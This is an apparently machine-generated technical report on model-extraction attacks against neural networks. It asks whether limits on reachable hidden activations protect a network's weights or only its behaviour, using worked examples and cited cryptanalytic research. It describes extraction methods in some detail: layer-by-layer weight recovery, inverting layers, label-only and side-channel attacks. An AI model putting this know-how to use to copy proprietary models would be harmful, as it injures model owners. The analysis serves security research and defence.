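# Whether architectural constraints on hidden activations protect neural networks against model extraction

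## Model extraction and the claim that hidden activations limit it

Model extraction means recovering a neural network's weights, or copying its behaviour, by querying the network or observing it running, without access to the stored weights. A copy spares the attacker most of the expense of data, tuning and training. A provider that charges per query also loses any customer who obtains a copy. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, add two other motives. Someone who has copied a spam or fraud filter can search the copy for inputs that evade the original, and a copy can leak information about private training data.

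Many extraction attacks recover a network one layer at a time, starting from the input. To attack a deep layer, the attacker must send it chosen values, but the earlier layers can only produce some values. This limit has led to the suggestion that some networks resist extraction because of how they compute, even though nobody designed them to. How useful that resistance would be depends largely on whether the owner wants to protect the exact weights or what the network does.

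### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called its bias. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed non-linear function, the activation function, and passes on the result, its hidden activation. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer's width is its number of neurons, and the network's depth is its number of layers.

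Take a network with two inputs, a hidden layer of two ReLU neurons A and B, and one output neuron that applies no activation function:

$$z_A = 2x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad z_B = x_1 - x_2 + 2$$

$$y = 3\max(0, z_A) - 2\max(0, z_B) + 1$$

The network has depth two, a hidden layer of width two, six weights and three biases. For the input (1, 4), the pre-activations are 5 and −1. Neuron A outputs 5 and neuron B outputs 0, so the network's output is 3 · 5 + 1 = 16. Larger networks do the same kind of arithmetic with many more parameters. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) used as a target an image classifier with 193 million parameters.

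### What the attacker wants

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred papers, distinguishes stealing a model's exact properties, such as its weights, from copying its behaviour approximately. Jagielski and colleagues make finer distinctions.

The easiest goal on their scale is task accuracy, which requires the copy to perform the task well but allows it to make different mistakes from the original. With only 4,000 queries and a pool of unlabelled training images, they trained a copy of a ten-class image classifier whose accuracy came within 0.29 percentage points of the original's.

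Fidelity means giving the same answers as the original model, mistakes included, and it is hard to achieve by training a copy. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the exact data and settings used to train the original. Agreement with the original still reached only about 93.4% on ordinary test images and about 60% on random inputs, because randomness in training gives each copy a slightly different function.

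Functional equivalence is stricter again: the copy's outputs must agree with the original's on all permitted inputs. Computers round numbers, so Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, allow a stated error. Two networks *f* and *g* are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs *S* if

$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

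The exact weights of a ReLU network are beyond anyone who sees only inputs and outputs. The small network above shows why. Multiply everything that goes into neuron A by ten, so that its pre-activation becomes 20*x*₁ + 10*x*₂ − 10, and cut its outgoing weight from 3 to 0.3. Every output stays the same. Swapping A and B changes nothing either. When cryptanalysts report that they have recovered the weights of such a network, they mean up to changes of this sort. (An attacker who can measure the pre-activation itself, through a leak in the hardware, can tell the rescaled neuron from the original one.)

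A copy can also reproduce a network's behaviour without recovering most of its weights. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang tried to copy a network of 200 hidden units that computed whether a string of 200 bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. They found only 46 of the units, but their copy still classified 99.7% of test strings correctly. The missing units matter only when a string has far more or far fewer than 100 ones, which almost never happens in random strings. An owner who wanted to keep each unit secret could consider this extraction a failure, but not an owner who sold parity answers.

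### What the attacker sees

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The service usually turns the logits into scores, which are positive and add up to one, by taking exponentials and rescaling. Jagielski and colleagues list five grades of output that a service might return. For a classifier with the classes cat, dog and horse, and logits of 2, 1 and 0, they look like this:

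| What the service returns | Example |
|---|---|
| Hard label | cat |
| Label and its score | cat 0.67 |
| The *k* highest scores (here *k* = 2) | cat 0.67, dog 0.24 |
| All scores | cat 0.67, dog 0.24, horse 0.09 |
| Logits, the raw output | 2, 1, 0 |

Each step up the scale gives the attacker more information. Even the full set of scores loses some information about the logits, since logits of 7, 6 and 5 produce the same three scores. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) defines the bottom of the scale as a service that returns only the index of the largest logit, or the smallest such index if there is a tie.

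Tramèr and colleagues showed how much a score can be worth. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, computes a score *p* from *d* inputs as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta .$$

Every query therefore yields one linear equation in the unknown weights *w* and bias β, and *d* + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for all of them. An attacker who sees only labels must instead search for the boundary between classes. For neural networks and multiclass regression, their label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation-solving did. The attacks were slower but still worked, and *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) later reported what its authors believed to be the first practical functionally equivalent extraction from labels alone.

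An attacker can also use a side channel, which reveals information about the running computation through its memory accesses, timing or power use, and may not need the model's output. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) combines a side channel with hard labels.

### From learning by query to cryptanalysis

The mathematics of model extraction predates commercial prediction services. Baum (1991), in *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, proved that a learner who can choose the queries can learn, in polynomial time, a two-layer network of threshold units (neurons that are either on or off) with up to four hidden units. Baum's aim was to train networks better, not to steal them. Lowd and Meek recovered the weights of linear classifiers in 2005, which Oliynyk and colleagues count as the earliest model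 stealing attack. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues attacked commercial prediction services. On Amazon's, they extracted a logistic regression model, which they had trained themselves as a stand-in victim, with 650 queries in 70 seconds. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues treated extraction as a problem in cryptanalysis, in which the weights correspond to a secret key, the attacker's queries to chosen plaintexts, and the layers to the successive rounds of a cipher. Cryptographers needed decades to build ciphers that withstand chosen plaintexts, so Carlini and colleagues wrote that it would be "deeply surprising" if networks that nobody designs for the purpose did so by accident. They extracted a network of 100,000 parameters with about three million queries in under an hour. Their attack depends on the ReLU consisting of straight pieces, and they conceded in a footnote that any activation function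 without this property would stop it, though this applied only to their own method. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) cites a paper by Asselineau, Derbez, Fouque and Minaud on extracting deep networks with non-linear activations, which was at the CRYPTO conference by August 2026.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

Carlini and colleagues begin with the first layer, because the attacker chooses its input directly. They recover its weights from critical points, the inputs at which some ReLU neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero. The attacker can then compute the first layer's output for any input, treat the second layer as the first layer of a shorter network, and repeat the procedure until every layer is recovered. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which was enough to prevent recovery of the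 third, until they added a step that makes the early layers' recovered weights more precise before continuing.

They also assumed that the attacker knows the depth and all the widths. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes that assumption with an attack that guesses the widths in order, starting from the first hidden layer. If the guess for one layer is too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in a run of zeros, which reveals the error.

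An attacker can directly choose the values that enter the first layer, but to get chosen values into a deeper layer, they must find an input to the whole network that makes the earlier layers produce them. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, asked how the attacker can undo the layers already solved to find such an input, and whether the earlier layers can always produce the chosen values.

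They answer the first with algebra. Suppose the attacker knows a layer's weight matrix *W*, its bias vector *b* and its activation function σ, and wants the layer to put out the values *t*. Then

$$\sigma(Wx + b) = t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = W^{-1}\big(\sigma^{-1}(t) - b\big).$$

The attacker inverts the activation function, subtracts the biases, and multiplies by the inverse of the weight matrix. A numerical least-squares routine can replace the matrix inverse. This assumes that the attacker can invert the activation function without much loss of accuracy.

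The small network shows how the second question arises. Suppose the attacker has solved neurons A and B and wants to send the values 5 and 2 to the output neuron. Solving 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 = 5 and *x*₁ − *x*₂ + 2 = 2 gives the input (2, 2), which delivers those values. Now suppose the attacker wants 5 and −1. Solving the linear equations without the ReLU gives (1, 4), the input from the first calculation, but this input delivers 5 and 0 because the ReLU replaces neuron B's −1 with 0. No other input produces 5 and −1 either. The reachable set of a hidden layer is the set of all vectors of hidden activations that some permitted input produces. Here it consists of all pairs of numbers that are zero or greater, so (5, −1) lies outside it.

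Once several layers have been solved, the attacker works backwards through them, and the answer at each step must lie in the reachable set of the network's preceding layer. If a service filters or normalises its inputs, this difficulty already arises at the first layer, and Spielman and colleagues would then treat that layer like any deeper one.

### The claim and the warning against relying on it

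Spielman and colleagues attacked networks inside an enclave, a region of a processor whose memory the hardware shields even from the machine's administrator. Their side channel was the pattern of memory accesses made by an activation function, which changes when the pre-activation crosses certain thresholds. They could make the inputs to the first layer as large as they needed, but the same activation functions that leaked that layer's weights limited the inputs to later layers. A sigmoid neuron, for example, outputs only values between 0 and 1, so the next layer's pre-activations may stay far below the higher thresholds unless the layer is wide or some of its weights are large. From this they concluded that "certain networks might not be vulnerable to our attack".

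The claim has some merit. A limit on reachable values is a mathematical fact about the network, so neither more queries nor a faster computer will make a ReLU output −1. The owner does not have to do anything extra to get this limit. The obstacle also exists outside enclaves; Carlini and colleagues, who had access only to inputs and outputs, named control of the inner layers as one of three core difficulties. They call it "actually impossible" to change one hidden value at will without changing the others in an expansive network, where each layer is wider than the one before.

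They still extracted weights from deeper layers. They made small random changes to the input, computed the resulting hidden values, and used those to solve for the next layer's weights, so they didn't need to produce particular hidden values. Where inactive neurons left gaps, they combined partial solutions from several inputs. An unreachable hidden value therefore stops an attack that needs it, but a different attack may work without it.

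After making this observation, Spielman and colleagues warn that "security guarantees should never assume a certain network architecture". Whether an attacker can reach the thresholds depends on weights set by training, which nobody chose for security. Spielman and colleagues also doubt that everything their attack misses is worth recovering. They note that very small weights probably contribute little, and that an attacker could replace them with a fixed value and get an "equivalent (though not identical)" network.

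The observation is compatible with the warning because it concerns a single attack, while the warning concerns what an owner may count on. The broader claim that limits on hidden activations protect networks against extraction in general goes beyond what Spielman and colleagues wrote. It would have to hold against attackers who use only the activation values that occur. If the aim is to protect the network's behaviour, whatever the attacker cannot learn would also have to affect the outputs, and the claim looks weaker here. In the small network, no input makes neuron B send −1 to the output neuron, so a copy that mishandles that case can still be right on every input.

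## How activation function, width and weight scale bound the reachable hidden values

In the two-neuron network, only the ReLU kept the pair (5, −1) away from the output neuron. In most networks, the widths of the layers and the sizes of the weights rule out further values. All of these limits follow from the definition of the reachable set. Let $R_0$ be the set of permitted inputs, and let layer *k* have the weight matrix $W_k$, the biases $b_k$ and the activation function σ. Then

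$$R_k = \{\, \sigma(W_k h + b_k) \;:\; h \in R_{k-1} \,\}.$$

Anyone who knows the first *k* layers, whether the owner or an attacker who has already recovered them, can study $R_k$ without sending any queries.

### Range

The activation function limits what a single neuron can pass on.

| Activation function | Formula | Output range | What the next layer can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | (0, 1) | positive values below 1 |
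| Tanh | (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)) | (−1, 1) | both signs, sizes below 1 |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | [0, ∞) | zero, and positive values of any size |
| Softplus | ln(1 + e^z) | (0, ∞) | positive values of any size |
| ELU | z if z > 0, otherwise α(e^z − 1) | (−α, ∞) | positive values of any size, negative values above −α |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | about [−0.17, ∞) | positive values of any size, slightly negative values |

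Here α is a positive constant, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The first five ranges come from Spielman and colleagues, except that they give ReLU's as (0, ∞), which leaves out zero.

Unlike the other activation functions, GELU falls before it rises as the pre-activation *z* increases. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that its output is negative for every negative *z* and approaches zero from below as *z* goes to −∞. *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) puts the minimum of about −0.17 near *z* = −0.75. Every output between −0.17 and 0 therefore has two possible pre-activations. For example, −0.25 and −1.5 both give about −0.10. An attacker inverting a GELU layer has two options for a target in this range and none for a target below −0.17.

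These limits apply to a neuron's output, and the next layer's pre-activations can still be negative. Spielman and colleagues write that, negative biases aside, a sigmoid layer cannot send negative values into the next layer, but a negative weight in that next layer turns a positive activation into a negative contribution. The attacker cannot choose the direction of a sigmoid neuron's contribution, because the sign of the connecting weight determines whether it raises or lowers the next pre-activation.

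ReLU outputs have no upper bound, so an attacker who needs large values can scale up the input. In the two-neuron network, the input (2, 1) produces activations of 4 and 3, (20, 10) produces 49 and 12, and (200, 100) produces 499 and 102. Once the biases are negligible, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the activations by roughly ten, and later ReLU layers pass this growth on as long as some of their neurons stay active. Scaling up the input of a sigmoid or tanh layer only pushes its outputs towards the ends of their range.

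### Width

A layer is contractive if it has at most as many neurons as the layer before it, and expansive if it has more. Suppose the first layer is contractive and the attacker can send any input. To produce chosen pre-activations in *n* neurons, the attacker solves *n* linear equations in at least *n* unknowns. A solution exists unless one neuron's weights are an exact linear combination of the others', which almost never happens in a trained network. The attacker can therefore produce every vector of hidden activations that the activation function's range allows.

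Carlini and colleagues call a network "sufficiently contractive" if, at the layer in question, every vector of pre-activations below a certain size can be produced by some input. They point out that this requires widths that never increase, but that such widths don't guarantee it in deeper layers, because a ReLU layer passes on no negative values. Suppose that ReLU neurons A and B feed neurons C and D, whose pre-activations are A − B and A + B. C can take any value and D can take any value from zero up, but C = 3 and D = 1 together would need A = 2 and B = −1. Scaling the target down to 0.003 and 0.001 doesn't help, because B would still have to be negative. Carlini and colleagues test for this by trying to compute a suitable input from the layers they have already recovered, which uses no queries. If the attempt fails, they switch to a less efficient method. They remark that almost all interesting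 networks in practice are expansive somewhere.

In an expansive first layer, the attacker can vary fewer inputs than there are neurons. With two inputs and four neurons, the possible pre-activations form a plane in a four-dimensional space. The activation function bends this plane into a curved surface that still has only two dimensions, so a target picked at random from the four-dimensional space will almost certainly not lie on it.

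Spielman and colleagues trained a network with a layer of this shape to multiply two numbers. The network has two inputs, four sigmoid neurons, eight more sigmoid neurons and a ReLU output. A sigmoid neuron is "on" if its output is above ½, which happens when its pre-activation is positive. The first four neurons have 2⁴ = 16 conceivable on/off patterns, but each neuron switches along a straight line in the input plane, so the layer can produce at most as many patterns as there are regions when four lines divide the plane.

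Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, count such regions by adding the lines one at a time. A new line crosses each of the *m* existing lines at most once. These crossings split it into at most *m* + 1 pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. The number of regions grows from 1 to 2, 4, 7 and finally 11, so at least five of the 16 patterns never occur. Pascanu and colleagues were counting for ReLU neurons, but sigmoid neurons switch along the same lines. For *m* neurons and *d* inputs, the maximum is

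$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{m}{i},$$

which equals 2^*m* when *d* is at least *m*. A contractive first layer can therefore show every pattern.

For a concrete case, let the four pre-activations be

$$z_1 = x_1, \quad z_2 = x_2, \quad z_3 = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \quad z_4 = x_1 - x_2 + \tfrac12 .$$

If the first two neurons are off, neither input is positive, so the third neuron must be off too. That rules out two patterns, and similar arguments rule out three more.

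The attacker can drive even fewer patterns to full saturation, where every output is as close to 0 or 1 as desired. This requires moving the input ever further out without leaving the region, so the region must extend to infinity. According to Pascanu and colleagues, four lines in general position (no two parallel, no three through one point) enclose $\binom{3}{2} = 3$ bounded regions, which leaves eight patterns that can saturate. In the example, the pattern off, on, off, on occurs only inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, ½) and (−½, 0), where the outputs of the first, second and fourth neurons stay between 0.37 and 0.63.

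### Scale

Even a saturated sigmoid layer can only move the next pre-activation as far as the weights allow. A neuron with *n* sigmoid inputs $h_i$ computes $z = b + \sum w_i h_i$. Each $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so a positive weight adds less than $w_i$ and a negative weight subtracts less than its own size:

$$b + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i \;<\; z \;<\; b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i .$$

With tanh inputs, the limits are *b* minus and *b* plus the sum of all the weights' sizes, an interval twice as wide.

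To see how the interval grows, suppose the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. About half of them are negative and contribute nothing to the upper limit. The average contribution across all the weights is $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4*s*, so the positive weights add up to about 0.4*ns*. Developers often start training with *s* near 1/√*n*, which keeps typical pre-activations at a similar size in narrow and wide layers. The sum is then about 0.4√*n*.

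| Sigmoid inputs *n* | Upper sum if *s* = 0.1 | Upper sum if *s* = 1/√*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 40 |

Spielman and colleagues suggest that denser networks are more expressive "and therefore more vulnerable". This holds if the weights stay the same size as the layers widen. If the weights shrink as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the width, quadrupling the width only doubles the largest hidden value a neuron can reach. A neuron without a bias would then need nearly 50,000 sigmoid inputs to reach 88.7, where the exponential function they attacked overflows. Training changes the weights, so finding the limit for a trained network requires adding up its actual weights.

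The interval is only an outer limit. Give a next-layer neuron the weights −1, −1, 1 and 1 on the four sigmoid neurons above, and no bias. The interval runs from −2 to 2. To get close to 2, the attacker would have to turn the first two neurons off and the last two on, which is one of the impossible patterns. In fact, the pre-activation never reaches 1, because the third neuron's output is always smaller than the first two outputs combined. (If *x*₂ is at most 1, the third output is no larger than the first. If *x*₁ is at most 1, it is no larger than the second. If both inputs exceed 1, the first two outputs add up to more than 1.)

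If the first layer is contractive and its inputs are unrestricted, an attacker can normally reach every saturated pattern, and can push any neuron in the next layer as close as they like to either end of its interval. They usually can't do this for all of that layer's neurons at once, because different neurons need different patterns.

### Depth

Each later layer can receive only the values that earlier layers can produce. In Spielman and colleagues' multiplication network, the eight second-layer neurons could show at most 163 of their 256 activation patterns even if the attacker chose their four inputs freely. In reality, the attacker can only move those inputs on a two-dimensional surface.

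The ranges can shrink as well. Take a stack of equally wide sigmoid layers without biases, in which each neuron's positive and negative weights cancel out, and let *S* be the sum of their sizes. The first layer's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the second layer's pre-activations lie between −*S*/2 and *S*/2. The sigmoid turns these into outputs in a narrower range around ½, which limits the third layer more tightly, and so on. With *s* = 1/√*n*, *S* is about 1.6 for layers of four neurons and about 8 for layers of 100:

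| Layer | Output range, 4 neurons per layer | Output range, 100 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.02 to 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.02 to 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.02 to 0.98 |

The sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼, so the range shrinks with depth towards the single value ½ when *S* is 4 or less. When *S* is above 4, the range settles at a fixed width. With *s* = 1/√*n*, *S* reaches 4 at about 25 neurons per layer. Depth therefore shrinks the range severely in very narrow networks and in networks with small weights, but hardly at all in wide networks with ordinary weights.

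In ReLU networks, depth mainly reduces the number of independent directions in which an attacker can change the hidden values. Near any given input, some neurons are inactive and output a constant zero, so small changes to the input can't pass through them. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) defines a layer's space of control as the set of small changes that an attacker can make to the values entering it. The dimension of this space is the number of independent directions available to the attacker. The paper measures it in an image classifier with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. Over 10,000 random inputs, the average dimension was 127 after the first hidden layer, 80 after the second, 71 after the third, and 68 from the fourth to the last.

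The number of degrees of freedom does not halve at every layer, even though about half the neurons are inactive. Each weight matrix mixes the remaining directions before the next ReLU acts, so many of them are preserved in the active neurons. But later layers cannot restore a lost degree of freedom.

The 68 dimensions describe the reachable set only near a single input. A distant input usually activates different neurons and makes different directions reachable, so the whole set consists of many such pieces. Pascanu and colleagues constructed networks in which the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. However, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves an upper bound, independent of depth, on the average number in randomly initialised networks. A typical deep network may therefore have far fewer activation patterns than its architecture allows.

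### Biases, bounded inputs and normalisation

A bias shifts the interval without changing its width. If the bias is larger than the combined magnitude of the negative weights, the pre-activation is positive on every input and a ReLU neuron never switches off, which creates a separate problem for attacks that look for the switching point. Biases also add the three patterns in the sigmoid example that cannot saturate. Without biases, the four lines would all pass through the origin and cut the plane into eight regions that extend to infinity.

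Both Carlini and colleagues and Canales-Martínez and colleagues assume that the attacker can send any real numbers as input. A service that accepts only pixel values between 0 and 1 prevents the attacker from scaling inputs up, so even its ReLU layers have an upper bound. Under this restriction, the two-neuron network's pre-activations run from −1 to 2 for A and from 1 to 3 for B, so B is always active. The four-neuron sigmoid layer can produce only four of its 11 patterns (ignoring inputs exactly on the edge) and cannot fully saturate any of them.

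How many patterns such a restriction removes depends on the weights. Pascanu and colleagues show that any arrangement of lines can be shrunk and shifted so that all its regions intersect a given ball. A layer of the same shape with different weights and biases could therefore produce all 11 patterns on inputs between 0 and 1.

With layer normalisation, a standard step in language models, scaling the input also has practically no effect on the output. The step subtracts the mean from a vector of *d* numbers, rescales the result to length √*d*, and then applies trained scale factors and offsets. If a block of layers ends with this step, its outputs all lie on a stretched and shifted sphere. When *d* is 3, they lie on an ellipse in three-dimensional space.

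Most current transformers, the networks behind language models, normalise at the start of a block instead and add the block's result to the original vector:

$$g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x .$$

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that a block computing $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ can produce every vector if *f* is continuous. To produce a target *y*, the attacker needs an *x* that satisfies $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The normalised vector has bounded size, so $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ does too. The right-hand side is therefore a continuous map that sends a sufficiently large ball into itself, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some *x* in that ball satisfies the equation. A chain of such blocks can also produce every vector, but plain two-layer networks with ReLU or GELU cannot for a substantial share of possible weights.

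This removes the limit on the values passed between blocks, but not the limits inside a block. A neuron that receives the normalised vector has a bounded pre-activation however large *x* becomes. If its weights have standard deviation 1/√*d*, and the normalisation has no trained scale factors or offsets, the weighted sum stays between about −√*d* and √*d*.

Jiang and Haghtalab also assume that the attacker can feed in any vector, though they note that deployed language models normally accept only discrete tokens. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, the number of possible inputs is finite, so the reachable set is finite too. Their proof doesn't provide a fast way to find the required input.

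### Impossible values and rare ones

An attacker may be able to construct hidden values that never appear in millions of random queries. If 256 ReLU neurons in a first layer are each independently active on half of all inputs, they are all active together on one random input in 2²⁵⁶, so in practice random sampling won't find an example. But Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that an attacker can usually invert a first layer that is no wider than its input, which makes such an example easy to find. In their image classifier, this gives the attacker all 256 degrees of freedom in the second layer's input, compared with an average of 127 at random inputs.

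Rounding makes some values in the reachable set hard to work backwards from. To make a sigmoid neuron output the value *t*, the attacker needs a pre-activation of ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)). At *t* = 0.9999, an error of one millionth in *t* shifts the required pre-activation by about 0.01, so the attacker loses most of the precision when working backwards through saturated neurons. Rounding can also add values to the reachable set. Mathematically, a sigmoid is always less than 1, but Spielman and colleagues found that TensorFlow Lite's version returns exactly 1 for some inputs.

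The interval bound can rule out some hidden values, but proving that a value is reachable requires finding an input that produces it, as Carlini and colleagues try to do in their test. Neither method shows whether an attacker needs the value.

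## Whether unreachable values hide the function or only the weights

An attacker who only wants a working copy never needs a hidden value that no input produces. To see why, cut the network after layer *k*. The early part φ turns an input into hidden activations, and the late part *g* turns those into the output:

$$f(x) = g(\varphi(x)), \qquad \varphi(x) \in R_k \ \text{ for every permitted input } x .$$

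Suppose a copy has the same early part $\varphi$, and its late part $\hat g$ agrees with $g$ on the reachable set $R_k$. Then $\hat g(\varphi(x)) = g(\varphi(x))$ for every permitted input $x$, so the copy is functionally equivalent to the original, no matter how $\hat g$ handles values outside $R_k$.

Single weights can drop out of the function in the same way. Take a network with one input *x*, two first-layer neurons and one second-layer neuron:

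$$A = \max(0,\, x-1), \qquad B = \max(0,\, -x), \qquad C = \max(0,\; B - wA - 1).$$

Suppose *w* is positive. When *x* is above 1, B is zero and C's pre-activation is below −1, so C outputs zero. When *x* is 1 or less, A is zero, so *w* has no effect. C therefore gives the same outputs whether *w* is 0.1 or 100. A weight like this is unreachable because it doesn't affect any output the attacker can obtain, however many queries they make. (Cryptanalysts have measured how common such weights are in trained networks.) A negative *w* would make C active at large *x*, so the attacker can learn that *w* isn't negative, which is all they need to know about *w* to make a copy.

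*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) uses this reasoning as a step in an attack. The layers after the first ReLU layer receive only non-negative inputs. Once the attack has recovered the first layer, it therefore queries the rest of the network only on non-negative inputs, and guarantees a correct result only on those inputs. That is enough to reproduce the whole network exactly.

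### Inputs the attacker could not send

The argument assumes that people will use the copy on the same inputs the attacker could query. Consider again the two-neuron network behind a service that accepts only inputs between 0 and 1, which keep neuron B always active. Nothing in the outputs then shows that B has a ReLU at all. An attacker might copy the network as

$$y = 3\max(0, z_A) - 2 z_B + 1,$$

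which is exactly right on every input the service accepts. For the input (1, 4), the original gives 16 and the copy gives 18. An owner who also runs the network internally, on unrestricted inputs, has kept something from the attacker. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, work out when a ReLU network with one hidden layer can escape this problem, so that its outputs on a bounded set of inputs fix its weights.

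Smooth activation functions remove this protection, at least in theory. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) shows that if a tanh network has *P* parameters and the attacker knows its architecture, the exact outputs at almost any 2*P* + 1 points determine its output everywhere. A tanh version of the two-neuron network has nine parameters, so 19 queries would contain enough information. All 19 could come from a tiny region of the input space, because tanh networks are analytic functions, and the values of an analytic function on any small region determine it everywhere. A ReLU network, by contrast, can change slope just outside the region the attacker queried.

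For some networks, the attacker can work out how the late layers respond to a hidden value that no input produces. Suppose the hidden value is *x*², which is never negative, and the late layers compute *g*(*u*) = *a* + *bu*. No real input produces a hidden value of −1, but *f*(0) = *a* and *f*(1) = *a* + *b*, so the attacker can calculate *g*(−1) = *a* − *b* = 2*f*(0) − *f*(1).

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overparameterization*, extend this trick to deep networks whose activation function is an even power, such as the fourth power. To send a chosen value to a deep layer, they work backwards through the layers they have already recovered. Where they need the fourth root of a negative number, they take a complex root, so the input they calculate for the whole network is complex. The service accepts only real inputs, but the network computes a polynomial, so they can calculate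 its output at the complex input from its outputs at several real ones.

This method recovers every weight, to any accuracy, with a number of queries that grows as a power of the number of inputs *d*. It works only under strict conditions: the network has no biases, each layer is narrower than the one before, no weight after the first layer is negative, and the weight matrices are well-conditioned. The exponent grows roughly as the square of the depth *L*, so with 100 inputs and three layers, the leading term 100^(*L*²) is 10¹⁸. That makes the attack impractical, but it shows that an unreachable hidden value can sometimes still be determined.

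### Behaviour that is reachable but rare

Some behaviour affects the output so rarely that an attacker is unlikely to come across it. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give an example with one input and three ReLU neurons:

$$F(x) = \max(0,\, x-a) + \max(0,\, x-a-\delta) - \max(0,\, 2x-2a-\delta).$$

The output is zero except between *a* and *a* + δ, where it rises to δ/2 and falls back. An attacker who doesn't know *a* has to place a query inside this interval, which takes a number of queries proportional to 1/δ. Binary search doesn't help, because the output is zero on both sides of the interval and so doesn't indicate which half to search. With weights of this size, the bump also has little effect on average accuracy, since a copy that always outputs zero has a total squared error of only δ³/12 over the whole line.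 Chen, Klivans and Meka point out that multiplying the bump's height by δ^(−3/2) makes this total independent of δ, so a rare behaviour can matter on average if the weights are very large.

With many inputs, rare behaviour can be far harder to find. The following example was constructed for this report. Let *s* be a secret string of *d* bits containing |*s*| ones, and let a single ReLU neuron compute

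$$f(x) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{d} (2s_i - 1)\,x_i - |s| + \tfrac12 \Big).$$

The weight on input *i* is +1 if the *i*th secret bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. For a bit string *x*, the weighted sum is |*s*| minus the number of positions where *x* differs from *s*. The output is therefore ½ at *s* and zero at every other bit string. For the secret 101, the neuron computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 3/2).

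An attacker who may send real numbers can read all *d* bits of the secret in *d* queries. To read bit *i*, they set input *i* to *d* and all the others to zero. If the bit is 1, the output is *d* − |*s*| + ½, which is at least ½. If it is 0, the output is zero. For the secret 101, the queries (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) return 1.5, 0 and 1.5.

Now suppose the owner adds a layer that first clips each input to the range from 0 to 1, using two ReLU neurons per input:

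$$c_i = \max(0, x_i) - \max(0, x_i - 1), \qquad f(x) = \max\Big(0,\; \tfrac12 - \sum_{i=1}^{d} |c_i - s_i| \Big).$$

The output is now positive only if the clipped input lies within a total distance of ½ from *s*. Every *c*ᵢ must then be closer to the correct bit than to the wrong one, so rounding the clipped input gives *s*. A query that returns zero therefore rules out at most one string. In the worst case, the attacker needs nearly 2^*d* queries, or about 3 · 10³⁸ for 128 bits.

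The protection comes from a limit on hidden activations. To repeat the earlier attack, the attacker would need the two neurons for input *i* to output *d* and 0. But whenever the first outputs more than 1, the second outputs exactly one less, so that pair is unreachable. No method that uses only inputs and outputs can get around this, because the count of 2^*d* applies to all such methods.

Yet a copy that always outputs zero is right on every bit string except *s*. If the ten inputs are instead real numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the copy is wrong even less often, about once in 3.7 billion draws. The clipping therefore protects the weights very well but hardly protects the network's typical behaviour. Whether this protection is useful depends on what the network is for. If it checks passwords, the copy fails on the only input that matters, the correct password.

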